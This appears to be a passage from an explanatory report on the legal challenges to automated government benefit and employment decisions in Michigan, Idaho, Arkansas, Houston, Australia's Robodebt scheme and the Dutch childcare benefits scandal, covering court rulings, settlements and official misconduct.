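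In his 2021 opinion, Lawson applied the *Mathews* factors to the questionnaire and concluded that the agency gained little, if anything, from withholding its reasons, and that adding a basic reason to the form would have cost little. If redesigning the form had cost $50,000 (an invented figure), preventing one wrongful loss of $473 in every 500 cases would have covered it. The agency could also have tested the system early by having staff redo 100 findings, for about $10,000 at the same hourly rate. With an error rate of 93%, that sample would almost certainly have shown more than 80 mistakes.

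### Suing the state

In 2015 Grant Bauserman, Teddy Broe and Karl Williams sued the agency in Michigan's Court of Claims, which hears claims against the state. The first dispute in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* was over when the six-month filing period began. The agency argued that it began when the agency issued its notices, which would have barred many people before they knew they had a claim. The claimants argued that it began when the agency took their money, and in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court agreed. As the Michigan Court of Appeals later recounted, this meant that Bauserman and Broe had filed on time but Williams had not.

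In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court then held in July 2022 that the state had to pay damages for violating its own constitution, except where the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The vote was 4–3, according to Associated Press' *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022). The U.S. Supreme Court had gone the other way for the federal Constitution a few weeks earlier. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) reports its view that judges who create such remedies without authorisation from Congress are making policy. Michigan's majority could answer that state courts, unlike federal ones, have general common-law powers.

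The state settled for $20 million that October. The settlement covered people who had to pay, or who lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard. It excluded people whom the agency had accused but never collected from. About 3,200 people shared the money, an average of roughly $6,250 each before legal fees.

### Suing officials and vendors

The *Cahoo* plaintiffs sued nineteen agency employees and three contractors personally. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim proceed against the officials. The officials had argued that no earlier case concerned software like this. The judges replied that people had created MiDAS, and that accepting the argument would let officials escape liability by adopting new technology.

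The claimants then had to prove their allegations, and the case shrank. Lawson refused to certify a class, so the suit covered only the people named in it. He dismissed Hyon Pak's claim because Pak had received and answered the older, clearer questionnaires. The outcomes for the defendants were as follows:

| Defendants | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fourteen agency employees | Out of the case by December 2020 |
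| Three managers in collections, fraud investigation and bankruptcy | Won in March 2021, for lack of evidence that they had approved the forms or policies |
| Geskey and the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey | Won on appeal in June 2023 |
| SAS, a software company | Out of the case by December 2020 |
| FAST and CSG | Lost their motions to end the case in 2020 and 2021, with claims still pending in June 2023 |

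FAST argued that it had only coded the rules the agency gave it. Lawson answered that Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and that a computer program was plainly not a representative. CSG had a better argument on the logic trees, since it did not write them, but Lawson thought a jury could find that the wrongful decisions were a foreseeable result of CSG's advice.

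Geskey and Moffet-Massey won because of qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they broke clearly established law. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit explained that its earlier ruling had assumed the agency cut off people's current benefits without a hearing, which *Goldberg* forbids. The evidence now showed that the four remaining claimants had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them, and that the agency took nothing from them until months or years after sending notices that offered an appeal. The court found no precedent that clearly prohibited this procedure.

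The court gave considerable weight to notices that the claimants said they had not seen. It also declined to decide whether the forms violated the Constitution, so an official who later approves a similar questionnaire can still say that the law is unclear.

### Why the remedy took ten years

In August 2015 Moffet-Massey turned off the automated findings after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The Department of Labor told her the next month that an automated system may not make fraud determinations, and she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The state agreed to suspend collections under the automated system and review the old findings only after a separate federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*. The review ended in August 2017. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

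Refunds returned what the agency had taken, but they didn't compensate anyone for an eviction or a bankruptcy. The state had admitted most of the errors by 2017, but the Bauserman claimants spent five more years establishing that they had sued on time and that the state could owe them damages. After the ruling, the legislature had to approve the settlement money, which it did in autumn 2022, according to SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022). The lawyers and the agency still had to work out what each claimant had lost. The court gave final approval on January 29, 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began issuing fraud findings.

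## Secret formulas for home-care hours in Idaho and Arkansas

In the 2010s, Idaho and Arkansas each used a formula to decide how much help disabled people could get at home through Medicaid. These decisions were harder to dispute than Michigan's fraud accusations, which an innocent person could at least deny. People whose help was cut had to find the mistake in a calculation that the state had not explained to them.

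### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho's program pays for care at home or in the community for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for an institution. Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill's March 2016 decision in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* describes how the state set each person's yearly budget. An assessor met the person and usually a guardian or relative, then ticked boxes on a form of about six pages. The choices for toileting, for example, were independent, supervision, assistance and total support. The assessor entered the answers into software called the budget tool, which attached a dollar amount to each one. The assessor judged what the person needed but had no say in the dollar amounts.

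The calculation was a sum:

B = c + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

B is the budget, c is a starting amount, and each a is the amount, positive or negative, for one answer. The budget of one plaintiff, K.C., started at $24,476.75 for 2011–12. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before it applied the rest of her answers.

In July 2011 Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare mailed notices of reduced budgets. The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group, represented the people affected. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint* put the largest cuts at 42%. The notices gave no reason for the cuts. According to the ACLU of Idaho, the department called the reasons trade secrets, and a lawyer for the plaintiffs told Courthouse News that it had refused to show anyone the formula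 until the plaintiffs sued. The department had built the tool itself to distribute public money, so it is hard to see how disclosing the formula could have helped a competitor.

The court blocked the cuts, and the department had to release the documents behind its calculations. A later order extended the protection to everyone in the program, restoring more than $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*.

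The lawsuit also revealed how the department had built the tool. The department started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and others had missing or absurd values, including a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, and nobody found out at the time why it had rejected the others. Winmill wrote that the department lost 66% of its sample, but going from 3,512 records to 733 is a loss of 79%.

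The department replied that the remaining sample was still statistically significant. That addresses random error, but the bigger problem is that the lost records may have differed from the ones that survived. The department's own analyst found that the region around the city of Caldwell had far fewer usable records than expected for its size, which he blamed on a change in record-keeping. As a result, budgets there depended largely on what care had cost elsewhere in Idaho.

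Department officials estimated that the tool set budgets too low for as many as 10% or 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 people. The department knew that it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. A manager testified that lawyers had advised against testing it during the lawsuit. Officials used to reconsider budgets by hand when participants asked, and 62% of those budgets increased. People with adequate budgets had little reason to ask, so the tool was probably wrong much less often than that. But the department had abolished these reviews, its best source of information about the tool's mistakes.

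### What Idaho's plaintiffs won

The budget also depended on scores from a booklet of about 20 pages, the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised. The assessor rated how well the person did tasks such as "says last name when asked", then copied the points by hand onto worksheets and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at specific questions and answers but not copy them, and hearing officers would not make the department produce the booklet. Its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said copying would cost it money and let people prepare their answers.

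Winmill weighed this under *Mathews*. Nobody could prove that an assessor had added wrongly without the pages showing the sums. The publisher had a legitimate concern, but the department could address it by releasing only the scoring pages and worksheets, under a court order restricting their use. Winmill found a due process violation. Apart from the question of whether people could check the tool, he also held that it was unreliable enough to deprive them of property arbitrarily.

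The appeal process had further faults. Officials would raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, and neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase. Officials gave no reasons when they refused an increase. A hearing officer could send a case back but could not change the budget. There were 859 participants who had no guardian and did not live with a close relative, and a manager said she knew of nothing the department did to make sure they could appeal.

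Winmill gave the department 90 days to produce four plans: to open the scoring pages to participants and hearing officers, to find a competent helper for each person who appealed, to define "health and safety", and to improve the tool and test it regularly. He let the parties decide how to make the repairs because their experts disagreed. He also refused to rule that every cut made for budget reasons unlawfully put a person at risk of being institutionalised. The department agreed in a partial settlement that the public could inspect and copy its budget formulas, so he did not have to make a final ruling on whether the Constitution lets a state keep such a formula secret.

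Later in 2016, a broader settlement promised participants copies of the scoring book and clearer notices, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. It also required a new budget system. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says that the state has yet to introduce a fair one, and that in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official who works with the parties, to speed up the process.

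Idaho then considered another assessment tool. Its publisher bars Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual, and Idaho asked the court for permission to enforce that policy. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused. In a passage that the ACLU of Idaho quotes, she wrote that withholding the manual even during appeals "defies logic". An agency can avoid this dispute by requiring disclosure of the manual in its contract with the publisher.

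### Arkansas's tiers

For about seventeen years, nurses at the Arkansas Department of Human Services decided how many hours of help with bathing, dressing and eating each person needed. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Chief Justice John Dan Kemp (2017) described the software that the department began using instead in 2016. It used the answers to 286 questions to place each person in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed allowance between 6 and 81 hours a week. Nurses could not change a tier they thought was wrong, a restriction that Australia later adopted for aged care.

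Most recipients could get fewer than 40 hours, with more for people who met special criteria such as needing a breathing machine, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. An assessor scores four tasks (getting out of bed, using the toilet, dressing and eating) from 0 for no help to 4 for complete help, and the software applies the first row that fits:

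| Condition | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Breathing machine or feeding tube | 60 |
| 12 to 16 points | 37 |
| 8 to 11 points | 24 |
| 0 to 7 points | 12 |

Mr Hale scores 4, 4, 3 and 1, which gives him 12 points and 37 hours a week. At his next assessment he manages a sandwich by himself, so the assessor scores eating as 0. That one answer takes him to 11 points and 24 hours, a loss of 13 hours a week, when a nurse might have taken off one or two. A neighbour who improves from 16 points to 12 loses nothing. Someone who comes off a feeding tube drops from 60 hours to at most 37, even if feeding them by mouth takes a carer longer. In Idaho's formula, a changed answer moved the budget only by the difference between two amounts, though that difference could be large.

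These are the weekly hours of the seven people who sued, before and after the change:

| Plaintiff | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley Ledgerwood | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Louella Jones | 40 | 19 | 53% |
| Peggy Sanders | 48 | 21 | 56% |
| Marcus Strope | 56 | about 32 | 43% |
| Winnie Winston | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Dana Wolf | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Michael Yarra | 42 | 33 | 21% |

By May 2016 the Arkansas formula had reduced hours for 47% of recipients and increased them for 43%, and the plaintiffs argued that the most severely disabled people had lost the most. The program-wide figures don't show whether the nurses or the formula came closer to what people needed. The evidence was much clearer for Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis. She testified that on 19 hours of care a week she went without food because she could not prepare it and had to stay in soiled clothes.

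### A challenge to the rulemaking

The Arkansas plaintiffs won without proving that the formula was wrong. State law requires an agency to give 30 days' notice of a new rule, including its substance, and to accept comments. The department's August 2015 notice said it was combining two programs and raising a pay rate from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter hour. The formula was in the same 242-page packet, but the notice did not mention that the formula would replace the nurses' judgment. In December the department wrote to recipients that they would "continue to receive the same services".

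The plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, made an argument similar to Citron's claim about miscoded rules in Colorado. Judge Wendell Griffen agreed that the switch to the formula had general and future effect. In February 2017 he temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs or cutting their hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that order in November. In May 2018 he barred the formula altogether "unless or until" the department properly adopted it.

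Three days later the department took an emergency rule containing the same formula to a legislative committee, which approved it. An emergency rule can last up to 120 days and needs no public comment, but the agency must find an imminent danger to the public or a need to comply with federal law. Griffen called the emergency "manufactured" and held the department in contempt. The state's Supreme Court reversed him in April 2019. Justice Shawn Womack wrote for the majority that Griffen's order had required only that the department adopt the formula properly, and that the emergency procedure was proper. Kemp (2019), dissenting in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*, pointed out that the official who signed the emergency finding had testified that she knew of no facts to support it.

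By then the department had adopted a new final rule and the circuit court had dissolved the injunction, as the Supreme Court of Arkansas noted in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). So an Arkansas agency that loses a case like this may adopt the same formula again if it follows the required procedure. Going back to the nurses would also have been difficult, because the federal Medicaid agency told the state that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

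Public comment could still improve a formula, since recipients and their nurses are well placed to notice thresholds like the one that cut Mr Hale's care by 13 hours. But an agency can read the comments and keep the thresholds. Someone who loses hours under a properly adopted formula needs a different claim, such as the one brought in Idaho, and the *Ledgerwood* rulings do not decide whether such a claim would succeed.

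### Houston's secret scores

Idaho's department had its own formula, but in the Houston teachers' case the school district could not see how its ratings were calculated, because the software company SAS kept the method as a trade secret. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the public parts of the method in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). SAS divided its estimate of a teacher's effect by the estimate's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five ratings, so a teacher at −2.01 was rated lower than one at −1.99.

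Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. An appeals court held that due process entitled them to run their own tests. Smith reasoned that the teachers were in a worse position, because a second laboratory can test the same urine but nobody could recompute a score without SAS's equations. The union's expert had tried and failed, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. The district argued that a hearing officer could treat the score as one factor among several. Smith did not believe that an officer would disregard it, given the district's target for removing low-scoring teachers.

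The district also argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed, and said the remedy was to strike down the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. Under this approach, a court can protect a vendor's secrets and still stop an agency from firing people on the basis of them.

Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". Winmill had been stricter about reliability in Idaho, perhaps because officials there admitted that the tool failed some participants, while an expert for the teachers in Houston agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Smith's ruling only denied the district's request to end the due process claim before trial, and the parties then settled. The American Federation of Teachers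 said this ended dismissals based on the scores in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The Houston union later sued over a different evaluation system because the district had not gathered teachers' views, and won a temporary order blocking it, according to Texas AFT's *Changes in the works for state's teacher evaluation system*.

### Rights to evidence

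All three groups had received some kind of explanation. Idaho sent copies of the assessment form, Arkansas published its rule, and Houston gave teachers a guide to reading their scores. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that such explanations let a person understand a decision but not test whether it is correct. He proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation", which would let the person, or a licensed representative, submit altered inputs and see whether the result changes. The organisation would not have to reveal how its system works, and the right would apply in ordinary appeals, before anyone sues.

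Stewart supports this with 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. He warns that selection effects almost certainly explain much of the gap, since lawyers prefer strong cases. His coding is also a problem, because in borderline cases he recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which plaintiffs with a good case are more likely to be able to do.

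The proposal would work well for Mr Hale. His representative could change the eating score back to 1, see the hours rise from 24 to 37, and know exactly which answer to dispute. In Idaho it would reveal more than Stewart intends, because anyone who changed the answers one at a time could work out every amount in the sum. That is a benefit for a public formula, but a vendor with a simple product would probably object. In Houston it would have been expensive, because the district said correcting one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everybody. Teachers there also lacked much of the test data they needed to know what to change.

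Waldman (2019), in *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that procedural rights are enough, because companies will bend procedures to serve their own interests. He wants independent auditors to examine the code and governments to abandon systems that fail. The Idaho case partly supports him, since participants won nearly every procedural point and were still waiting for a fair system eight years after the settlement. But their due process suit did reveal the discarded records. An auditor could have found those records in 2011, while a participant who tested only her own budget would have seen a consistent formula and no sign that it rested on 733 records.

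## Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Australian programme that came to be known as Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2020. It used data matching and a rules engine that could turn a mismatch into a debt. Michigan's unemployment agency averaged wages over a quarter, while Australia's government averaged them over a whole year and used the results to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. The Australian constitution has no due process clause, but people could appeal a debt to an independent tribunal. Tribunal members questioned the method in more than 400 cases, though their rulings helped few people other than those who had appealed.

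### What averaging does

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients with casual or part-time work report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's payments agency. The tax office's record comes from employers and gives a total for a whole year or a whole period of employment. Kyrou (2024), the tribunal's president, explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that Robodebt's software divided this total into equal fortnightly amounts and treated them as the person's true income.

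Here is an invented example. Tess Moran earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year she claims benefits, earns nothing and truthfully reports nothing. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. At A$1,000 a fortnight she would qualify for only A$150, so the software infers an overpayment:

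D = n × [b(r) − b(Y ÷ 26)]

Here n is the number of fortnights in which she claimed, r is the income she reported for each, Y is her income for the year, and b(x) is the benefit due to someone who earned x. For Tess, D is 13 × (600 − 150), or A$5,850. The department also assumed that recipients were at fault and added a 10% "recovery fee", which brings the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

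Suppose her neighbour also earns A$26,000, but all of it during the 13 fortnights in which he claims benefits, and he conceals it. He really owes A$7,800. The software calculates a debt of A$5,850 for him too, because the annual total doesn't show when he earned the money. The calculation cannot distinguish an honest claimant from a dishonest one, and in this example it also undercharges the dishonest one. A mismatch was a fair reason to ask both of them about their income.

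Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but people with steady full-time jobs seldom need these benefits. An expert witness to the later public inquiry pointed out on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. It can make a student who works full time over the summer appear to have worked through the term.

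### Who had to find the payslips

Before 2015, the department matched the same kinds of data, but a compliance officer manually reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, often asking the recipient and the employer for more information. Kyrou says Robodebt removed this review. The department gave recipients an income figure and left them to disprove it. If a recipient did not reply, or the department found the explanation unsatisfactory, it raised the debt. It then deducted money from current benefits, sent debt collectors to former recipients who did not respond, and often seized tax refunds.

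The department could require employers to supply pay records, but its officers stopped using that power. Recipients, who had no such power, had to find the records themselves. Some alleged overpayments dated back to 2010–11, so a person might need payslips from a café that had closed years earlier.

For decades, compliance officers had used an average as a last resort when a full investigation failed to establish someone's fortnightly earnings. The scheme's designers thought that the department was in the same position when a recipient ignored a letter. But those officers had first looked for evidence, for example by questioning the employer, and the scheme did not require this before averaging. Kyrou says that the law allowed averaging only as a last resort in very rare circumstances.

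Income averaging was common under Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, cites an internal brief from July 2015 that said recipients in the pilot had failed to respond in 60% of cases. The government planned about 867,000 "interventions" over three years. If the pilot's rate had held, about 520,000 of them would have gone unanswered and ended in income averaging. The department could carry out fewer than 30,000 manual reviews a year.

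The government expected to save A$1.2 billion, or about A$1,380 per intervention, enough to pay for several hours of an officer's time on each case. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the department could not have achieved those savings without automatic averaging. One reason was the cost of staff. Another is probably that officers who checked people's actual earnings would have found that many, like Tess, owed nothing.

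### The advice of 2014

Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. Human Services ran Centrelink and devised the proposal, while Social Services handled the law and policy on benefits. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, which required the department to use the income a person actually received each fortnight. The legal magazine LSJ, summarising the later inquiry, reports no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time. By January 2015, though, Social Services was telling Human Services that the proposal needed a change in the law.

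In February Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, received a minute about the proposal and authorised further work on it. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told Human Services that her department's "bottom line" was that officials could not change how they calculated income without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for the proposal, met two Social Services officers and told them, more than once by his own account, that there would be no averaging. He then had the proposal reworded to say that the approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", but the averaging remained. On 25 March the Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

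Withnell told investigators he had meant only that there would be no averaging beyond its traditional use as a last resort. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected this explanation, partly because he knew the department had too few staff for that many manual reviews, and partly because he had edited the July brief, which described debts that staff had raised from matched data when people did not reply. The commission found that he had deliberately misled the Social Services officers.

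It was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the Cabinet committee. Two of his subordinates sincerely believed that averaging a person's income when they did not respond was lawful, and he may have come to agree with them. The earlier public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the scheme, had concluded that he did intend to mislead the committee. The two bodies agreed about what he did but not about what he believed the law to be.

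### What the tribunal could not do

The scheme went online nationally in September 2016. Anyone who disputed a debt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review it, and the tribunal could set it aside. In the tribunal's first tier, a member heard the applicant in private, usually with nobody from the department present, and the tribunal did not publish the decision. Either side could then ask for a fresh review in the second tier, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its reasons.

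Terry Carney, a law professor at the University of Sydney and a long-serving member of the tribunal, heard one of these first-tier cases in early 2017. He used a power to require the department to answer specific legal questions, and he invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions skipped two of his questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. He set the debt aside on 8 March, the date given in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He held that averaged annual data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a legal debt. It was the first of five such rulings he made.

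The department's lawyers found no grounds for challenging the decision. The department accepted the result for that person and kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases. Kyrou says it should have done so under its duties as a model litigant, the standard of fair conduct that the Australian government sets for itself in legal disputes. The department justified continuing on the grounds that not every tribunal member rejected averaging.

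Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. But according to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that the tribunal had not considered the relevant statutory provisions in those 114. Writing for the University of Sydney (2023), Carney counts only 220 rulings against the scheme, possibly because many of the 431 found only that the department had not proved its figures and did not rule on the method. Even on the higher count, the tribunal decided roughly one case for every 800 people who later joined the class action.

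People could formally contest these debts. They received notice of the discrepancy and an income figure to dispute, and an independent tribunal member could cancel the debt. But first-tier rulings did not bind other members, and because the rulings were not published, later applicants could not cite them. Only the department saw all of them. Kyrou reports that even the head of the department, who had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, did not hear about the adverse ones.

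Carney thinks the silence was deliberate. In his experience, the department "rapidly appealed" decisions that threatened a major policy (InDaily, 2023), but it never appealed a ruling against a robodebt. In *Robo-Debt Illegality* (AUSPUBLAW, 2018), published while the scheme was still running, he wrote that the government had reversed the onus of proof and had spent two years avoiding any occasion to defend this in public. Another explanation is that the department's lawyers had no legal error to appeal. The two explanations could both be true, and an internal recommendation from May 2018 supports Carney's. It advised against a challenge because one would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach.

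One case did reach the second tier in those years, but the applicant, Gosse, brought it, not the department. According to Austaxpolicy, he had already won a first-tier ruling that Centrelink must obtain his real fortnightly figures, and Centrelink had accepted that ruling. He appealed because he thought the resulting debt was still too high, so the lawfulness of averaging did not come up.

Carney applied for another term at the tribunal in the same year as his rulings, and the government did not reappoint him, though the timing alone does not establish that the rulings were the reason.

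Parliament has since replaced the tribunal. Under the legislation Kyrou describes, the new body must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and can refer an important case to a senior panel whose rulings other members must consider. Its president must also report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou thinks these powers would have brought the scheme before the panel by about March 2017. He concedes that the department could still have avoided a panel ruling. The obvious way would have been to settle every case it expected to lose. The president's duty to report would be harder to avoid, because a long run of settled cases is a pattern the president could report.

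The legislation also revives the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that used to monitor how federal agencies make decisions. The government had stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, the same budget that introduced Robodebt.

### What the Ombudsman knew

By the end of 2016 newspapers were reporting many complaints about the debts, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, began an inquiry. On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging. Staff there drafted a reply that referred to the 2014 advice and to new advice from January 2017, which accepted averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission later judged the 2017 advice wrong and thought that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

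The reply that went out on 23 February mentioned only the 2017 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission spent some time on the five and a half hours between the two versions, because none of the people involved could remember the change. It concluded that Wilson had probably removed the reference or ordered its removal, and she conceded as much. The Ombudsman's office then asked specifically for the earlier advice and received it on 1 March, along with an explanation that Wilson had approved. That explanation contained three false claims:

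- Human Services had changed how it would use averaging after Social Services raised concerns in early 2015.
- Social Services had stopped asking for legislation because of this change.
- The 2014 advice concerned a different proposal from the one that the government carried out.

Wilson knew by then that Human Services was averaging the income of people who did not reply, a practice her department had objected to in 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought she feared severe criticism if anyone discovered how the proposal had got past her. It did not accept every allegation against her. For example, it thought she had probably not considered the relevance of the lawyers' original instructions, rather than hidden them.

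The scheme survived even though the Ombudsman's staff had seen through this deception. A draft appendix from 10 March described the averaging process accurately, listed its defects and concluded that no statute authorised it. Somebody removed the appendix before publication, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no explanation for the removal. The published report, in April 2017, concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the legislation. Human Services, which had paused the scheme in January to make improvements, resumed it.

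### The end of the scheme and the repayments

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. Later that month a former student, Deanna Amato, won her case against the Commonwealth in the Federal Court. The government had conceded that its demand for the money was unlawful, so the court made its orders by consent, without hearing a defence of averaging.

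The government closed the scheme in June 2020. The New Daily (2023) reports that it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. In November 2020 the government settled a class action, *Prygodicz v The Commonwealth*, agreeing to return the money, A$751 million according to The Conversation, and to add A$112 million in interest, which it distributed in 2022. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* puts the class at about 450,000 people, so the interest came to about A$250 per person. The Nightly also reports A$1.76 billion in "forgiven" debts, which probably includes the refunds. As in Michigan, some of these people may have been overpaid, but averaging could not establish which ones.

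The first settlement included no compensation for distress or for the consequences of being pursued for debts. After the Royal Commission published what officials had known, the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement in September 2024 and brought new claims. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, plus up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Attorney-General Rowland wrote in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it.

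The court did so on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Divided among all 450,000 people, the sum would be about A$1,060 each. Those who registered in time should get more, since the others get nothing. People who chose a fixed payment can expect it between October 2026 and March 2027. For those who asked for an individual assessment, the administrators expect payments to start in mid-2028, thirteen years after the pilot. Carney (2020) had warned that rule-of-law protections would have to work faster in any future episode.

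### Six referrals and two findings

A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in August 2022. In her July 2023 report, commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted that day in his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. She found it remarkable that people had shown so little interest in whether the scheme was lawful, and she criticised public servants for dishonesty and collusion in hiding that it was unlawful. In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

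The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people referred to it. A retired High Court judge reconsidered the matter and recommended an investigation, and a deputy commissioner then held 35 days of private hearings. In March 2026 she published her findings that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not.

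Those four were Morrison, who later became prime minister; Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services; Annette Musolino, its chief counsel; and Catherine Halbert, a senior official at Social Services. The report accepts Morrison's evidence that he never asked officials to find a way around legislation. Halbert had helped write the false explanation to the Ombudsman, but she had not taken part in the dealings of February 2015 and had to reconstruct what had happened from documents and colleagues' accounts.

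The deputy commissioner did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Each had made important admissions in the private hearings, but the law that let her compel that evidence also bars its use in a criminal trial. She thought a prosecutor could not prove either case beyond reasonable doubt without it. She also made no recommendations, because the government had already tightened its rules for budget proposals and for answering the Ombudsman. However, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still listed Holmes's recommended law on automated decisions as "Ongoing".

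## Choosing whom to investigate for benefit fraud in the Netherlands

Australia's Robodebt software calculated debts, but agencies also use software earlier, to choose which claims an official should examine. In principle this is safer, because an official who examines a correct claim should find nothing wrong. But in the Netherlands, some parents who came under suspicion had to repay a whole year's childcare benefit over a small mistake.

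### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch childcare benefit covers much of the cost of a nursery or registered childminder for working parents. The benefits department of the tax authority pays it in advance, based on the income and childcare hours that parents expect, and adjusts the amount later. Parents pay the rest themselves and must be able to prove that they did.

In 2013 the department began using a risk classification model to score each new application, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign parents can qualify for the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, so the department did not need their nationality to assess the risk. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021)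 that the model gave the reviewing officials no reason for a high score, so they had no particular fact to check.

The department also pursued people in groups. After reports that gangs had registered Bulgarians in Dutch towns to claim benefits in their names, the department set up a team in 2013 to investigate intermediaries, including childminding agencies. If the team suspected an agency, the department could stop payments to the agency's clients before it had evidence against any of them. In 2014 it stopped payments to about 300 families who used an agency in Eindhoven. Staff reportedly assumed that 80% of the parents in such a group were cheating.

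The repayment rule made any mistake expensive. In an invented example, a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and a mother can prove that she paid €1,700 of her €2,000 share. The department held that a parent who could not prove paying the full share had no right to any benefit, so it would demand all €10,000 back. If the benefit were proportional to the €11,700 of costs she can document, she would be entitled to €9,750 and owe €250.

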